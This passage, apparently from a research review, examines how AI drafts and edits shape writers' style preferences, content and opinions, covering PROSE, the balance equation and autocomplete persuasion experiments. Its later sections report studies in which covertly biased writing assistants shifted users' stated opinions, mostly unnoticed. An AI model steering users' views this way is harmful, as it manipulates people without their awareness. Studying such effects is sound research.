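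Assuming a fixed preference is a reasonable convenience if the only goal is fewer edits. The assumption is harder to defend when someone treats the file of descriptions as a record of the writer's taste. The writer can correct a description she disagrees with, which is a useful safeguard if she has a view of her own. But if a few weeks of friendly drafts have given her a liking for friendly emails, she will read "brief and friendly" in the file and agree with it.

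### Learning from unaided writing

In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) object that a draft influences the edited text. In their example, a language model plays a user whose preference is "style targeted to young children". An assistant wrongly infers that this user likes a question-and-answer format, and summarises an encyclopedia article on hot dogs under four questions. When the user model edits the summary, it calls the sausages "yummy" and simplifies the wording, but keeps all four questions. When the same model summarises the article from scratch with the same preference, it writes two ordinary paragraphs.

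The preference never changes in this example, so the user isn't constructing one. The format stays because the preference doesn't rule it out, but the assistant can't tell from the edit that its guess about the format was wrong. Human editors also leave traces of the draft, as Baumler and colleagues found for personal style.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues therefore designed a method, PROSE, that learns from texts people write without starting from an AI draft. The user writes an email from notes, and the assistant separately writes a candidate from the same notes, following its current description of her. A language model compares the two emails and revises the description to bring the assistant's writing closer to hers. The assistant then writes a new candidate from the revised description, and the process repeats for up to five rounds.

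The email the writer sends Tom without help is very formal. If the first candidate begins "Hi Tom, just checking in", the model might add "use a formal greeting" to the description. The next candidate might have the right greeting but still sound apologetic, so the model would revise the description again. CIPHER makes only one inference from each edit and stores the new description without trying it out.

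PROSE then splits the description into parts and checks each one against the user's earlier texts of the same kind. A language model scores how far each text supports the part, from −2 (strongly contradicts) to 2 (strongly confirms), and PROSE discards parts with a low average score. In one run it dropped "include personal details about characters", which suited only one article. It also dropped "use rhetorical questions sparingly", because the user had asked them more often than that.

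To test PROSE, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built a benchmark, PLUME, in which the user and the assistant write separately and nobody edits. They had found that edit distance did not reliably show whether a text fitted a preference. Two haiku about hot dogs, written from the same instructions, were 17 tokens apart, while one of them was only 16 tokens from an ordinary sentence. PLUME instead uses a language model to score how well each text shows each part of the preference, again from −2 to 2. The preferences are deliberately unusual, such as being "blatantly sarcastic" or replacing every "and" with an ampersand, so that a model doesn't satisfy them by default.

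Assistants with no information about the user averaged −1.00, while those given the user's true preference scored 1.83. A version of CIPHER adapted to learn from writing samples scored 0.14, and PROSE scored 1.07. Assistants given the user's past texts without a description scored 1.37. Adding PROSE's description to the texts raised the score to 1.49, the highest without the true preference. When 16 people compared outputs, they favoured this combination over CIPHER 91.8% of the time and over past texts alone 69.4% of the time.

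PROSE's preference descriptions were less accurate than the writing based on them. On average, the judging model rated the descriptions between "slightly similar" and "moderately similar" to the true preferences. An assistant can apparently imitate someone well without an accurate description of what that person wants.

Of the three things people might mean by a writer's real preference, PROSE targets what she writes unaided, which for the email to Tom is an 8. Since no draft influenced her samples, PROSE avoids the problem in the hot dog example. But Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues still treat the samples as the product of a fixed set of preferences. A habit she picked up from her first employer and doesn't much like will recur in her emails and pass the consistency check as easily as a real taste. PROSE also doesn't have her choose between finished emails or look back on one she has sent,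 so it can't detect that she would choose the 3 or later wish for a 5.

PLUME can't expose this weakness, because its user is also a language model (GPT-4o) following preset preferences. This simulated user has no writing habits from a first employer, so its unaided writing matches its preferences by design, apart from any mistakes in following the instructions.

### How people edit differently from simulated users

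Simulated users might be acceptable stand-ins for people if they at least edited the way people do. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested whether they do by running similar experiments with GPT-4o and with people. The participants revised AI summaries of Wikipedia articles for an assigned audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers. One assistant learned nothing from the revisions, another received the participant's last five drafts and revisions as examples, and a third kept a running list of inferred preferences. GPT-4o revised 20 summaries in each run, with three runs for each pairing of an assistant with one of four audiences. Thirty people revised ten summaries each, for one of two audiences.

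When GPT-4o revised the summaries, both learning assistants beat the non-learning one after a single revision and then stopped improving. When people revised them, the assistant with examples showed no significant improvement between the first summary and the last. The assistant with the running list did improve, but only eight people used it, and all of them seem to have mainly cut sentences and reworded little. It was also slow to load, and Gröner and Chiou suspect that more committed participants gave up on it. They concluded that learning from revisions had not helped people, which contradicts the simulation.

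GPT-4o's revised texts also differed from people's. For the children's programme, they averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. GPT-4o's texts were easier to read by a standard formula, and people's had a more varied vocabulary, although short texts tend to score higher on vocabulary variety. Gröner and Chiou think GPT-4o's preferences are easier to infer because it writes in a more extreme and consistent style than people do and doesn't tire. The learning assistants also had limitations. One correctly recorded that a user had shortened a summary "significantly", but it didn't record the lengths, and its later drafts were no shorter.

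This is a small study with heavy exclusions. Of 76 recruits, 64 finished, and Gröner and Chiou removed 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged. They assumed the first summary always needed work, so they treated leaving it unchanged as a sign of low effort, but some of those participants may have thought it was fine. Looser exclusions didn't significantly change the conclusions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might imitate human editors better.

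The participants also rated how suitable each draft was before revising it, and these ratings were only weakly related to how much they then changed (a correlation of −0.32). People sometimes leave a draft they think is mediocre or rework one they think is good. A system like CIPHER, which treats a small edit as confirmation, would misinterpret both cases.

The instructions in this study told people to write for children or managers, and their audience stayed the same throughout. So GPT-4o was a poor substitute for human editors even when the goal was fixed. We don't know how much worse it would do as a substitute for people who work out what they want as they edit.

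### Edits from people at work

Studies that learn from edits people made for their own purposes are hard to find, partly because the companies that hold such edits rarely publish them. Jeong and colleagues could analyse edits from a real clinical product, but they trained their models on semi-synthetic edits because no public collection of clinicians' edits exists. To make these edits, they had three language models draft summaries of hospital stays, then had GPT-5.5 revise each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written for the same patient.

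Jeong and colleagues use the clinician's summary as a proxy for how a clinician would have edited the draft. This design makes the edits nearly independent of the draft, because three different drafts all move towards the same text. A real clinician might have kept much more of each draft. Nurse practitioners judged all 25 edits in a sample to be reasonable, but a busy clinician might not have made them. Jeong and colleagues don't claim that their edits exactly reproduce real ones.

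They also had a language model label each edit as a general improvement or a personal preference. Its labels matched the experts' majority verdict in 13 of 25 cases, and the experts were unanimous in only 16. If experts find it hard to tell the two apart with the whole note in front of them, a system should infer a preference from three changed words only tentatively.

A related problem is separating lasting preferences from one-off corrections. In *Learning What to Keep*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to split a user's feedback into single rules and predict which ones will apply to future requests. For example, it should keep a rule about short sentences and drop a correction to a date. With each of three language models, the method scored on average between 1.1 and 1.6 points higher than the best alternative. But a language model also wrote the feedback, based partly on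 preferences inferred from five of each user's past texts, so those preferences again existed before the draft. The labels have no category for a preference that the draft helped to create. If a writer came to like friendliness while reading a casual draft, the system would have to classify that preference as lasting or one-off, and a series of casual drafts could make it look lasting.

The closest thing to learning from real users' edits comes from customer service. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a system that takes notes for support staff. The staff correct mistakes and add missing details as the notes appear, and the system uses each correction in its next prompt. Later, a language model and human reviewers compare the original notes with the edited ones and keep only validated pairs for training, because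 some edits "may reflect individual preferences or case-specific requirements".

These are real edits by people who need the notes, but the reviewers are trying to filter out what a personal writing assistant would want to learn. That makes sense for a shared record of what a customer said, which is either accurate or not. The instructions in *DoubleAgents* do the reverse for emails by telling the model to learn only from edits that concern format or style. Those are the edits that the draft is most likely to have influenced.

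## When edits can reveal one preference for every draft

One edit to the email to Tom fits almost any account of what the writer wants. Many edits are more informative, especially if they cover both casual and formal drafts, because her edits to one kind can agree or conflict with her edits to the other. Misra and colleagues state a condition under which a writer's edits to every possible draft fit a single distribution over final texts.

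They describe a writer by her edit distribution, q(y′|x, y), the probability that she turns the draft y into the text y′, where x is her request and anything else the assistant can see. For one writer and one request, q might be 0.2 for turning a formal draft into a casual email and 0.68 for sending the formal draft unchanged. The developer doesn't know q and sees only one draft and one final text each time the writer uses the assistant.

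CIPHER assumes that a writer's preference doesn't depend on the draft. The edit distribution doesn't require this, since a writer who forms her preference while reading the draft also has one. Misra and colleagues introduce the assumption of a single preference only when they restrict the form of q.

### Three ways to train on one edit

Suppose the assistant drafts a formal email and the writer edits it into a neutral one before sending it. A developer can train the drafting model on this edit by imitation, which makes the model more likely to produce the neutral email for the same request. This training does not use the formal draft.

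The developer can also treat the edit as a choice. The writer preferred the neutral email to the formal draft, so the two texts form a preference pair, and training makes the neutral email more likely relative to the formal one. Misra and colleagues point out that a writer may only partly fix a draft, so her final text can be better than the draft but still a poor example for the model to copy.

The remaining option is to learn from how much the writer changes each draft. The developer records the edit distance, trains a second model to predict it for any given draft, and then trains the drafting model to write drafts with a low predicted distance.

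These methods treat an unchanged draft differently. Imitation treats it as a text worth copying, and cost training gives it a perfect score. It provides no signal for preference training, because the draft and the final text are identical. The difference could matter a lot, since participants in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues left most AI paragraphs unchanged.

### The balance equation

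Misra and colleagues assume that edits in opposite directions occur in a fixed proportion:

q(y′|x, y) / q(y|x, y′) = π∗(y′|x) / π∗(y|x)

They call this the balance equation. Here π∗ is the distribution of texts that an ideal drafting model would produce for the request x. The left side compares how often the writer turns y into y′ when given y with how often she turns y′ into y when given y′. If π∗ gives a casual email a probability of 0.5 and a formal one 0.2, she must turn the formal email into the casual one two and a half times as often as she does the reverse.

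The equation serves a similar purpose to the Bradley-Terry model, which researchers usually assume when they train on people's choices between AI answers. In that model, every answer has a score, and the gap between two answers' scores determines the odds that a person picks one over the other.

To see what the equation allows, consider a writer called Anna who sends one of three versions of an email: casual, neutral or formal. Let π give these versions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Whatever draft Anna gets, she moves to a different version y′ with probability 0.4π(y′), and otherwise she keeps the draft. Her edit distribution is then:

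| Draft | Sends casual | Sends neutral | Sends formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Neutral | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Formal | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.68 |

We can test whether π balances Anna's edits by multiplying the probability of each version by the chance that she changes it to another. For casual to formal, the product is 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, and for formal to casual it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The other two pairs also match, at 0.06 and 0.024. Her edits therefore fit one distribution exactly, even though she keeps between 68% and 80% of her drafts, depending on the version.

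Misra and colleagues give a more extreme example of a writer who satisfies the equation. She sends each text with the same probability whatever draft she gets, so the draft has no effect on her. The equation can also hold when the draft strongly affects what someone sends, as in Anna's case.

The equation is less plausible for some small edits. In Misra and colleagues' theory, π∗ gives every text the model might draft a probability above zero. The equation therefore implies that a writer who sometimes changes "ping" to "send" must also sometimes change "send" to "ping", which someone who hates the word "ping" would never do. The equation may still hold roughly for a broad feature such as formality, which people adjust in both directions.

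### Why repeated editing converges, and imitation falls short

Suppose an assistant gives Anna only formal drafts. After she edits them, 68% of the emails are still formal. If she kept editing the results as if they were new drafts, 49% would be formal after the second pass, 37% after the third, and 20.5% after the tenth, which is very close to the 20% in π.

This happens for two reasons. First, if a pile of drafts contains the three versions in the proportions of π, Anna's edits leave the proportions unchanged. She turns 4% of the pile from casual to formal and another 4% from formal to casual, and the other moves cancel in the same way.

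Second, any other pile gets closer to those proportions with each pass. Misra and colleagues ensure this by also assuming that the writer has at least some minimum probability, γ, of turning any draft into the best text (the one that π∗ makes most likely). If one pile has the proportions of π and another contains only formal drafts, each pass turns at least a fraction γ of both piles into the best text, so at most 1 − γ of the difference between them remains. Anna's best text is the casual email, which she produces at least 20% of the time from any draft, so the difference must shrink by at least 20% per pass. In her case it shrinks by 40%.

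A developer can train a model on a writer's edits, use it to write new drafts, collect edits to those, and train again. This has a similar effect to having the writer edit the same email many times, which nobody does in practice. Under Misra and colleagues' assumptions, the total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of texts drafted, so the average shortfall per text approaches zero.

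Training a model once to imitate the edits is equivalent to stopping after one pass. A model that copied Anna's edited emails would write formal emails 68% of the time, and a million more examples would only make its estimate of that 68% more precise. Misra and colleagues prove that the leftover error is at most proportional to 1 − γ times the distance between the original drafts and π∗. If Anna gets busier and moves to another version y′ with probability 0.1π(y′), π still balances her edits, but 92% of the formal drafts now stay formal. The imitating model copies that too, so its error grows as she edits less, even though π hasn't changed.

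Preference pairs can avoid this error because they compare edits in both directions. Given 100 casual and 100 formal drafts, Anna turns about 20 of the formal ones casual and 8 of the casual ones formal, the same ratio as 0.5 to 0.2. When she is busier, the numbers fall to 5 and 2, which keeps the ratio the same. If the model drafts one version more often than the other, the training method corrects for it. But if the assistant only drafts formal emails, there are no edits in the other direction to count. Misra and colleagues' guarantee for preference pairs therefore requires drafts that vary enough.

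Their guarantee for cost training requires accurate predictions of how much the writer will edit. It doesn't use the balance equation, so it can hold for people whose edits don't fit any single distribution. But a developer who relies on it learns which drafts the writer leaves alone without learning why.

### Writers whose edits don't fit one preference

Beth chooses among the same three versions. She finds casual drafts flippant, neutral drafts limp, and formal drafts stuffy. So she changes casual drafts to neutral, neutral drafts to formal, and formal drafts to casual, each with probability 0.3. She makes each reverse edit with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps the draft.

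No distribution balances Beth's edits. The neutral email would need three times the probability of the casual one to match her edits between the two. The formal email would need three times the probability of the neutral one, and the casual email three times that of the formal one, which would make the casual email 27 times as likely as itself. A quicker check is to multiply her edit probabilities around the cycle, which gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 in one direction and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 in the other. If a distribution balanced her edits, the two products would be equal, a rule called Kolmogorov's criterion.

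Repeated editing would still converge for Beth. Whatever draft she started from, she would end up with each version a third of the time, and an observer might conclude that she doesn't care about formality. But she reacts strongly to every draft, and her reactions go in a circle. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024), a textbook that covers random processes like these, uses such a steady clockwise flow to illustrate a process that is not reversible. Anna's edits are reversible, because at the proportions of π each move is as common as its opposite.

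This difference affects how easily an interface can influence a writer. In *Markov Stochastic Choice*, Valkanova (2024) studies a shopper who looks at one item on a shelf, compares it with another, and switches to the other with some probability. She proves that if the switching is reversible, preventing direct comparisons between some items doesn't change what the shopper chooses, provided that the shopper can still reach those items indirectly. If the switching isn't reversible, the arrangement of the shelf can change the choice.

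The same mathematics applies if an assistant replaces free editing with two buttons, "slightly more formal" and "slightly more casual", so nobody can switch directly between the casual and formal versions. If Anna and Beth otherwise edit as before, repeated editing would still leave Anna's emails 50% casual, 30% neutral and 20% formal. Beth's would go from a third of each to 8% casual, 23% neutral and 69% formal, because she could no longer turn a formal email into a casual one in a single step. A developer might wrongly conclude from the 69% that Beth prefers formal emails, when the two buttons caused the increase.

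Carla keeps every casual draft and every formal draft. She dislikes neutral drafts and turns them casual with probability 0.3 and formal with probability 0.1. Any distribution that balances her edits must give the neutral email a probability of zero, but it can split the rest between casual and formal in any way. So we can't rank those two versions from her edits. Her edits also break the condition that she can reach the best text from every draft, because she never changes a casual or formal draft.

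Carla turns neutral drafts casual three times as often as she turns them formal, but this doesn't show that she would rather have a casual email than a formal one she has already received. She may be indifferent between them, come to like whichever she sees, or prefer one but not enough to retype the email. The first draft she receives can determine which email she ends up with, however many times she edits. Valkanova finds the same for shoppers who only ever consider one group of items, such as sweet or salty snacks. For reversible shoppers who can reach every item, the starting point matters only if they stop early, as writers do when they edit an email once and send it.

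Some assistants infer a preference from such cases anyway. Gröner and Chiou had one assistant keep a running list of users' preferences and told it to infer them from the changes users had "made (or not made)". It could list a preference for formal emails if it gave Carla formal drafts, or for casual emails if it gave her casual ones.

### The drafting model is part of the target

So far, the test has been whether any distribution balances the edits. Misra and colleagues also give a formula for π∗, and it contains more than the writer's reactions. They define π∗ as the distribution that keeps expected editing low while staying close to the original drafting model, π_ref. The result is

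π∗(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(−c(x, y)/β)

where c(x, y) is the expected edit distance for the draft y, and β sets how strongly the model must stay close to its starting point. A text gets a high probability if the writer edits it little and if the original model was likely to write it anyway. Penalties for moving away from the original model are standard in RLHF.

Carla never edits casual or formal drafts, so both have an expected edit distance of zero, and their relative probability under π∗ depends only on how often the original model produces each. If that model writes nine formal drafts for every casual one, π∗ also makes formal emails nine times as likely. Under the theory, this would be optimal behaviour for Carla, although nothing she has done favours formal emails.

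The formula also creates a problem when the company changes its model and the writer stays the same. Suppose the formula and the balance equation agree for Anna with the current model. The company then releases a model that doubles the odds of a formal draft to a casual one and leaves the odds of neutral to casual unchanged. Anna reacts to each draft as before, so her expected edit distances stay the same, and the formula doubles the odds of formal to casual from 2:5 to 4:5. But the odds in the balance equation come from her edits, which still give 2:5, so the equation no longer holds for her.

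Adjusting β could restore the odds of formal to casual. But Anna edits neutral drafts more than casual ones, so a new β would also change the odds of neutral to casual, which were already right. One number can't generally compensate for changes to the probabilities of many texts. Misra and colleagues' worked example avoids this problem because its version of the formula leaves out π_ref, which amounts to assuming that the model drafts every text equally often.

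This makes π∗ a poor definition of what a writer prefers, though it may be a reasonable training target for a company that doesn't want its model to change too much. Someone who wants to learn about the writer would do better to use whatever distribution balances her edits, if there is one, instead of the formula. That distribution depends on how she reacts to each draft, not on how often the model produces it.

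### Strong and weak simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested their methods on Gao and colleagues' summary and email tasks, but with two versions of the simulated user. The strong user edits a draft to satisfy every preference on its list, such as "brief" and "second person narrative". The weak user edits for only some of the preferences each time. The same text would satisfy both users, but the weak user moves a draft towards it more slowly, which corresponds to a smaller γ.

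A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the drafts for training, and each user edited 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. The researchers then trained models on the edits and had each method produce 200 new texts per task. The strong user edited these new texts in every case. The table gives the average edit distance as a fraction of the draft's length, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
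|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and pairs together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, the imitation results fit the theory well. Training on the strong user's edits cut later editing by 43%, but training on the weak user's edits hardly helped, because the edited texts still contained much that the user would eventually want to change. For emails, the difference was in the same direction but small compared with the variation between runs.

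For emails, training on preference pairs worked equally well with either user's edits, as the theory suggests. For summaries, training on pairs from the strong user made the model worse than no training, which the theory doesn't explain. Models trained on pairs tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repeated text, so practical problems with training may have contributed to this result.

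Combining imitation and pairs gave by far the best summaries but barely improved emails when the edits came from the weak user. The method in the last row trains several models and gradually favours whichever one the user edits least. It had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method, by a negligible margin (0.159 against 0.161 for imitation and pairs together). The main patterns were similar when a different language model played the user in the final test. The researchers did not test cost training, which they found hard to implement.

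The weak user resembles a person who fixes the two worst things about a draft and sends it. This is a useful case to test, but as in the original tasks, no draft can change what the user wants. The drafting model also always picked the most likely next word, so it would write the same draft for the same request every time. The training data therefore couldn't show how a user would have edited a different draft for that request, which is the comparison in the balance equation. Misra and colleagues report no test of whether their simulated users satisfy the equation, and leave a study with human users to future work.

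### Too much effort, or a changed ideal

Even if a human study confirmed the balance equation, it would not explain why people keep so much of the draft. Two explanations fit Anna's edit probabilities equally well. She may be too busy to change anything 60% of the time, and otherwise ignore the draft and pick a version according to π. Or she may come to like whatever draft she gets 60% of the time, and otherwise pick according to π. In the second case, the draft forms her preference more often than not, yet her edits still satisfy the balance equation.

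The same ambiguity arises when a writer can adjust formality by any amount. Let θ be the formality that Dana ideally wants, d the formality of the draft, and y′ the formality of the email she sends. Her ideal is fixed, but editing takes effort, so she chooses y′ to minimise

(y′ − θ)² + k(y′ − d)²

The first term is her dissatisfaction with the email and the second is the effort of moving away from the draft, with k setting how much effort matters to her. Setting the derivative to zero gives y′ − θ + k(y′ − d) = 0, so she sends

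y′ = (θ + kd)/(1 + k)

Ella doesn't mind the effort of editing, but reading the draft changes what she wants. She starts with the same ideal θ, and the draft moves it a fraction a of the way towards d, to (1 − a)θ + ad. She then edits until the email matches her new ideal exactly. If a = k/(1 + k), her formula is identical to Dana's.

Suppose both start with an ideal of 3 and get a draft at 7, with k = 1 for Dana and therefore a = ½ for Ella. Both send a 5. Dana still wants a 3 and has settled for something stiffer, whereas Ella now wants the 5 she sent. A developer who sees only the draft and the final email can't tell that one of them is dissatisfied.

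Varying the draft doesn't help tell Dana and Ella apart. Given a draft at 1, both would send a 2, and their emails would match for every other draft too. An experiment that gives people different drafts can show whether the draft affects what they send, but not whether it does so through effort or by changing their ideal. It can also reveal the one draft that neither Dana nor Ella would change, which is a 3. So the developer could work out their common starting point without knowing whether a draft at 7 leaves them dissatisfied.

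Many people are probably a mixture. Someone with k = ⅓ whose ideal also moves a third of the way towards the draft would send the same emails as Dana and Ella. We can infer only the total pull of the draft from the data, because many combinations of effort and changed ideals produce the same total.

The exact match between k and a depends on the squared terms in Dana's formula, which are there for convenience, but the underlying problem remains without them. Whatever pattern of edits someone produces, we can always suppose that she wanted exactly what she sent and that her ideal depended on the draft. We can also suppose that her ideal was fixed, and assume whatever editing effort would produce the same pattern. Edits can make one of these explanations implausible, for example if it requires a tiny change to be enormously tiring, but edits alone can't rule it out.

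After the experiment by Baumler and colleagues, participants rated writing alone as more mentally demanding, time-consuming and effortful than editing an AI draft, although the differences were small (about a quarter of a standard deviation). Of the 81 participants, 58 said they would rather edit a draft in future even when personal style mattered, 20 would rather write alone, and 3 would use the draft as it was. These results make it plausible that people keep parts of a draft to save work. But the study compared editing with writing from scratch, whereas k concerns the extra effort of a large edit over a small one.

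To distinguish Dana from Ella, an experimenter has to use a task in which moving further from the draft doesn't take more effort. One such task is free rewriting. Dana and Ella read the draft at 7, and the experimenter then takes it away and asks them to write the email they would now like to send. A 3 takes about as much typing as a 5, so Dana should write a 3 and Ella a 5. But phrases Dana remembers from the draft may come to mind more easily, which would move her email above 3 without changing what she wants. Habit could also keep either email from matching what its writer wants, as it could in unaided writing.

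Another way is to have writers choose later between finished versions. If Dana and Ella each see an email at formality 3 beside one at 5, choosing either takes one click, so Dana should pick the 3 and Ella the 5. A slider that rewrites the email at any level of formality would work similarly, and the experimenter wouldn't have to guess which versions to offer.

When offered the choice, Dana might pick the 5 because she recognises it as her own work, so it would be better to have someone else write both versions at the same two levels. If Ella's ideal drifts back to 3 overnight, she would look like Dana when choosing the next morning, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that she had only been saving effort. Asking each writer to choose right after editing and again a few days later would distinguish a fixed ideal from one that the draft had moved temporarily.

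## What AI drafts do to the content and opinions of a text

An AI draft can influence what a writer says as well as how formally she says it. Suppose the draft of the email to Tom offers him another week, which had not occurred to her, and she leaves the offer in. The draft has changed her text. It may also have changed her opinion, so that she now thinks Tom deserves the week, or she may have kept the offer only to avoid rewriting the paragraph. Researchers can't tell which happened from her edits alone, but they can also ask people for their opinions after they finish writing.

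### Suggestions that arrive before the writer's own ideas

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how people write with an autocomplete assistant. Nineteen people from the US and UK wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Whenever they paused for a second or two, the assistant suggested the next words at the cursor. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the assistant's language model to argue for one side. Right after writing, each participant watched a replay of the session and explained what they had been thinking.

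Participants started with material of their own, such as friends they had made during the pandemic. When a suggestion appeared while they were still working out the next sentence, they stopped to judge it. One said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another found it easier to read a point and decide whether to agree than to come up with one. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing, because people mostly judge, adapt and extend the assistant's ideas and spend less time producing their own.

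People often accepted a suggestion because they broadly agreed with it, or because it didn't contradict what they meant to say. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". This is a low standard for accepting a suggestion, since the writer of the email to Tom would agree with many true statements about late reports that she doesn't want to send him.

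Participants then edited what they had accepted. One kept the sentence "overall, social media is good for society" but deleted "overall" because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms. An assistant could correctly infer from this edit that the participant dislikes sweeping claims, but not whether they would have made the claim without the suggestion.

Even a rejected suggestion could affect the content. Two participants disagreed with what the AI suggested and argued against it. Measured by edit distance, they had discarded the suggestion completely, but it had given them their topic.

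To see how common such effects are, Bhat and colleagues analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). People wrote alone in 462 sessions, with an assistant that supported social media in 423, and with one that criticised it in 406. A language model sorted the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text of posts written with it. Users of each assistant wrote more about the topics it favoured than people who wrote alone did.

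People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it, and 65% higher odds of writing about it in words they had typed themselves. Both figures probably overstate the suggestions' influence, because the assistant continues whatever a person has just typed, so someone already writing about bullying will see suggestions about bullying. The comparison between the groups doesn't have this problem, since the experimenters decided who got which assistant.

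The assistants saved little time. People took 31% of their text from the assistants on average but finished only about 20 seconds sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Bhat and colleagues estimate that people spent at least 37 seconds judging suggestions. People may still have found judging less tiring than composing, as some of them said in the interviews. It is unclear from the logs whether the assistants changed anyone's opinion as well as the text.

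### Opinions after the writing is done

Jakesch and colleagues had tested that directly. After writing their posts, all 1,506 participants in the original experiment answered a survey about their attitudes to social media, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts. The opinionated assistants shifted the opinions participants expressed both in their posts and in the survey.

Saving work could explain why someone kept a suggested sentence, but not why they ticked the matching answer in a survey. So this experiment shows that opinions changed as well as texts. At least some participants must have been more like Ella, whose ideal moves towards the draft, than Dana, who only wants to avoid the effort of editing. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, and people were also swayed when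 the researchers repeated the experiment with a different topic.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) describes two further experiments by several of the same researchers, with 2,582 people in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a lucky result afterwards. The issues included standardised testing in education, the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Again, both the essays and the survey answers moved towards the assistant's position, and most people were unaware of it.

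The follow-up also found that biased suggestions moved people's opinions more than arguments written in advance, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. If people had changed their minds only because they saw a new argument, reading one should have worked about as well. The researchers think the suggestions had more effect because people using the assistant end up writing the biased view themselves, and psychologists have found that people can be persuaded by what they write. The interviews by Bhat and colleagues fit this explanation. One participant accepted the assistant's general sentence about social media connecting people around the world, felt a need to explain why, and wrote about personal experience to support it.

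Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch. But these results may not apply directly to ordinary drafts, for two reasons. First, the experimenters made the assistants opinionated on purpose, and Bhat and colleagues say that the effects on opinion may depend on this. Second, the surveys came soon after the writing, and in 2023 the researchers were still investigating how long the effect lasts, according to AIhub. If it fades overnight, it would still affect the text that someone posts, but the writer might disagree with her own post the next day.

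### A finished answer or an outline

Autocomplete suggests a few words at a time, whereas an email assistant usually supplies the whole text. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) looked at how much of a longer AI text shows up in people's own writing. Forty-seven people read a short story by O. Henry and then completed an analytical task and a creative task about it. Each person had AI help with only one task, either a finished answer for the analytical task or an outline with key points and a suggested structure for the creative one.

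Welzel and Vincent compared every response with the AI text for that task, including responses from people who had never seen it, because people writing about the same story will use some of the same words anyway. They measured word overlap as the number of distinct words in both texts divided by the number in either. For the analytical task, overlap was 0.104 for people without the AI answer and 0.128 for people with it. The match in positive and negative sentiment rose from 0.070 to 0.147. Similarity in meaning rose only slightly, from 0.670 to 0.707, which could easily be chance.

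The outline had less effect on these measures, and only the match in sentiment rose reliably. Outlines may leave people freer to write what they want, but the outline and the finished answer came with different tasks, which could also explain the difference. The measures are also poor at detecting borrowed ideas, such as a suggested plot point that a person turns into a scene in her own words. In fact, more people said they had used the outline (22) than the finished answer (15), although about the same number saw each.

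When Welzel and Vincent asked whether people would have done the task differently without the suggestion, 28 of the 47 said yes. Fifteen people mentioned different ideas and 11 mentioned different wording. These answers are guesses about something that didn't happen, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison with people who had no help.

Welzel and Vincent found that AI help changed the text modestly and didn't reliably save effort. People with AI help took three to five minutes longer on average, though these differences could be due to chance, and people with the outline rated their task as more effortful than people without it did. Welzel and Vincent did not measure opinions.

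### Paragraphs that writers accept as their own view

Röttger and colleagues told writers to edit AI paragraphs until the text reflected their opinion. This is closer to how people would use an assistant that learns from edits. The researchers had planned to analyse edit distance, but edits were so rare and so small that the researchers instead recorded whether a writer had changed anything.

The AI model sometimes received the writer's own paragraph to improve or rewrite, sometimes a bulleted list of reasons, and sometimes only a rating from 0 to 100 of how strongly the writer agreed with the proposition. When it had only a rating, the model had to come up with the reasons itself. Even so, writers edited fewer than 30% of the paragraphs whichever input the model received, and they preferred the AI paragraph to their own more than half the time. Many people evidently accepted an argument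 for their position that they had not made themselves.

Saving effort could explain why they edited so little, but not why they then preferred the AI paragraph, since their own was already finished and just as easy to choose. They may have thought the AI model put their view better, or been persuaded by its reasons while reading. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it measured how readers perceived the paragraphs, not whether accepting one had changed the writer's mind.

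In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw a pop-up warning before they edited and again before they chose. One version said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why writers accept these paragraphs. That may go slightly too far, because the warnings were general, and a writer can know that AI models tend to exaggerate without noticing which sentence in a paragraph does.

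A third experiment, with 769 writers, tried to make the AI paragraphs less extreme. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference. The researchers then had the model write several versions and used other trained models to predict how extreme each version and the writer's own text would seem. They showed the writer the version whose predicted extremity was closest to that of her own text. This cut the extremity the AI added by 55%, but writers preferred the AI paragraph in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

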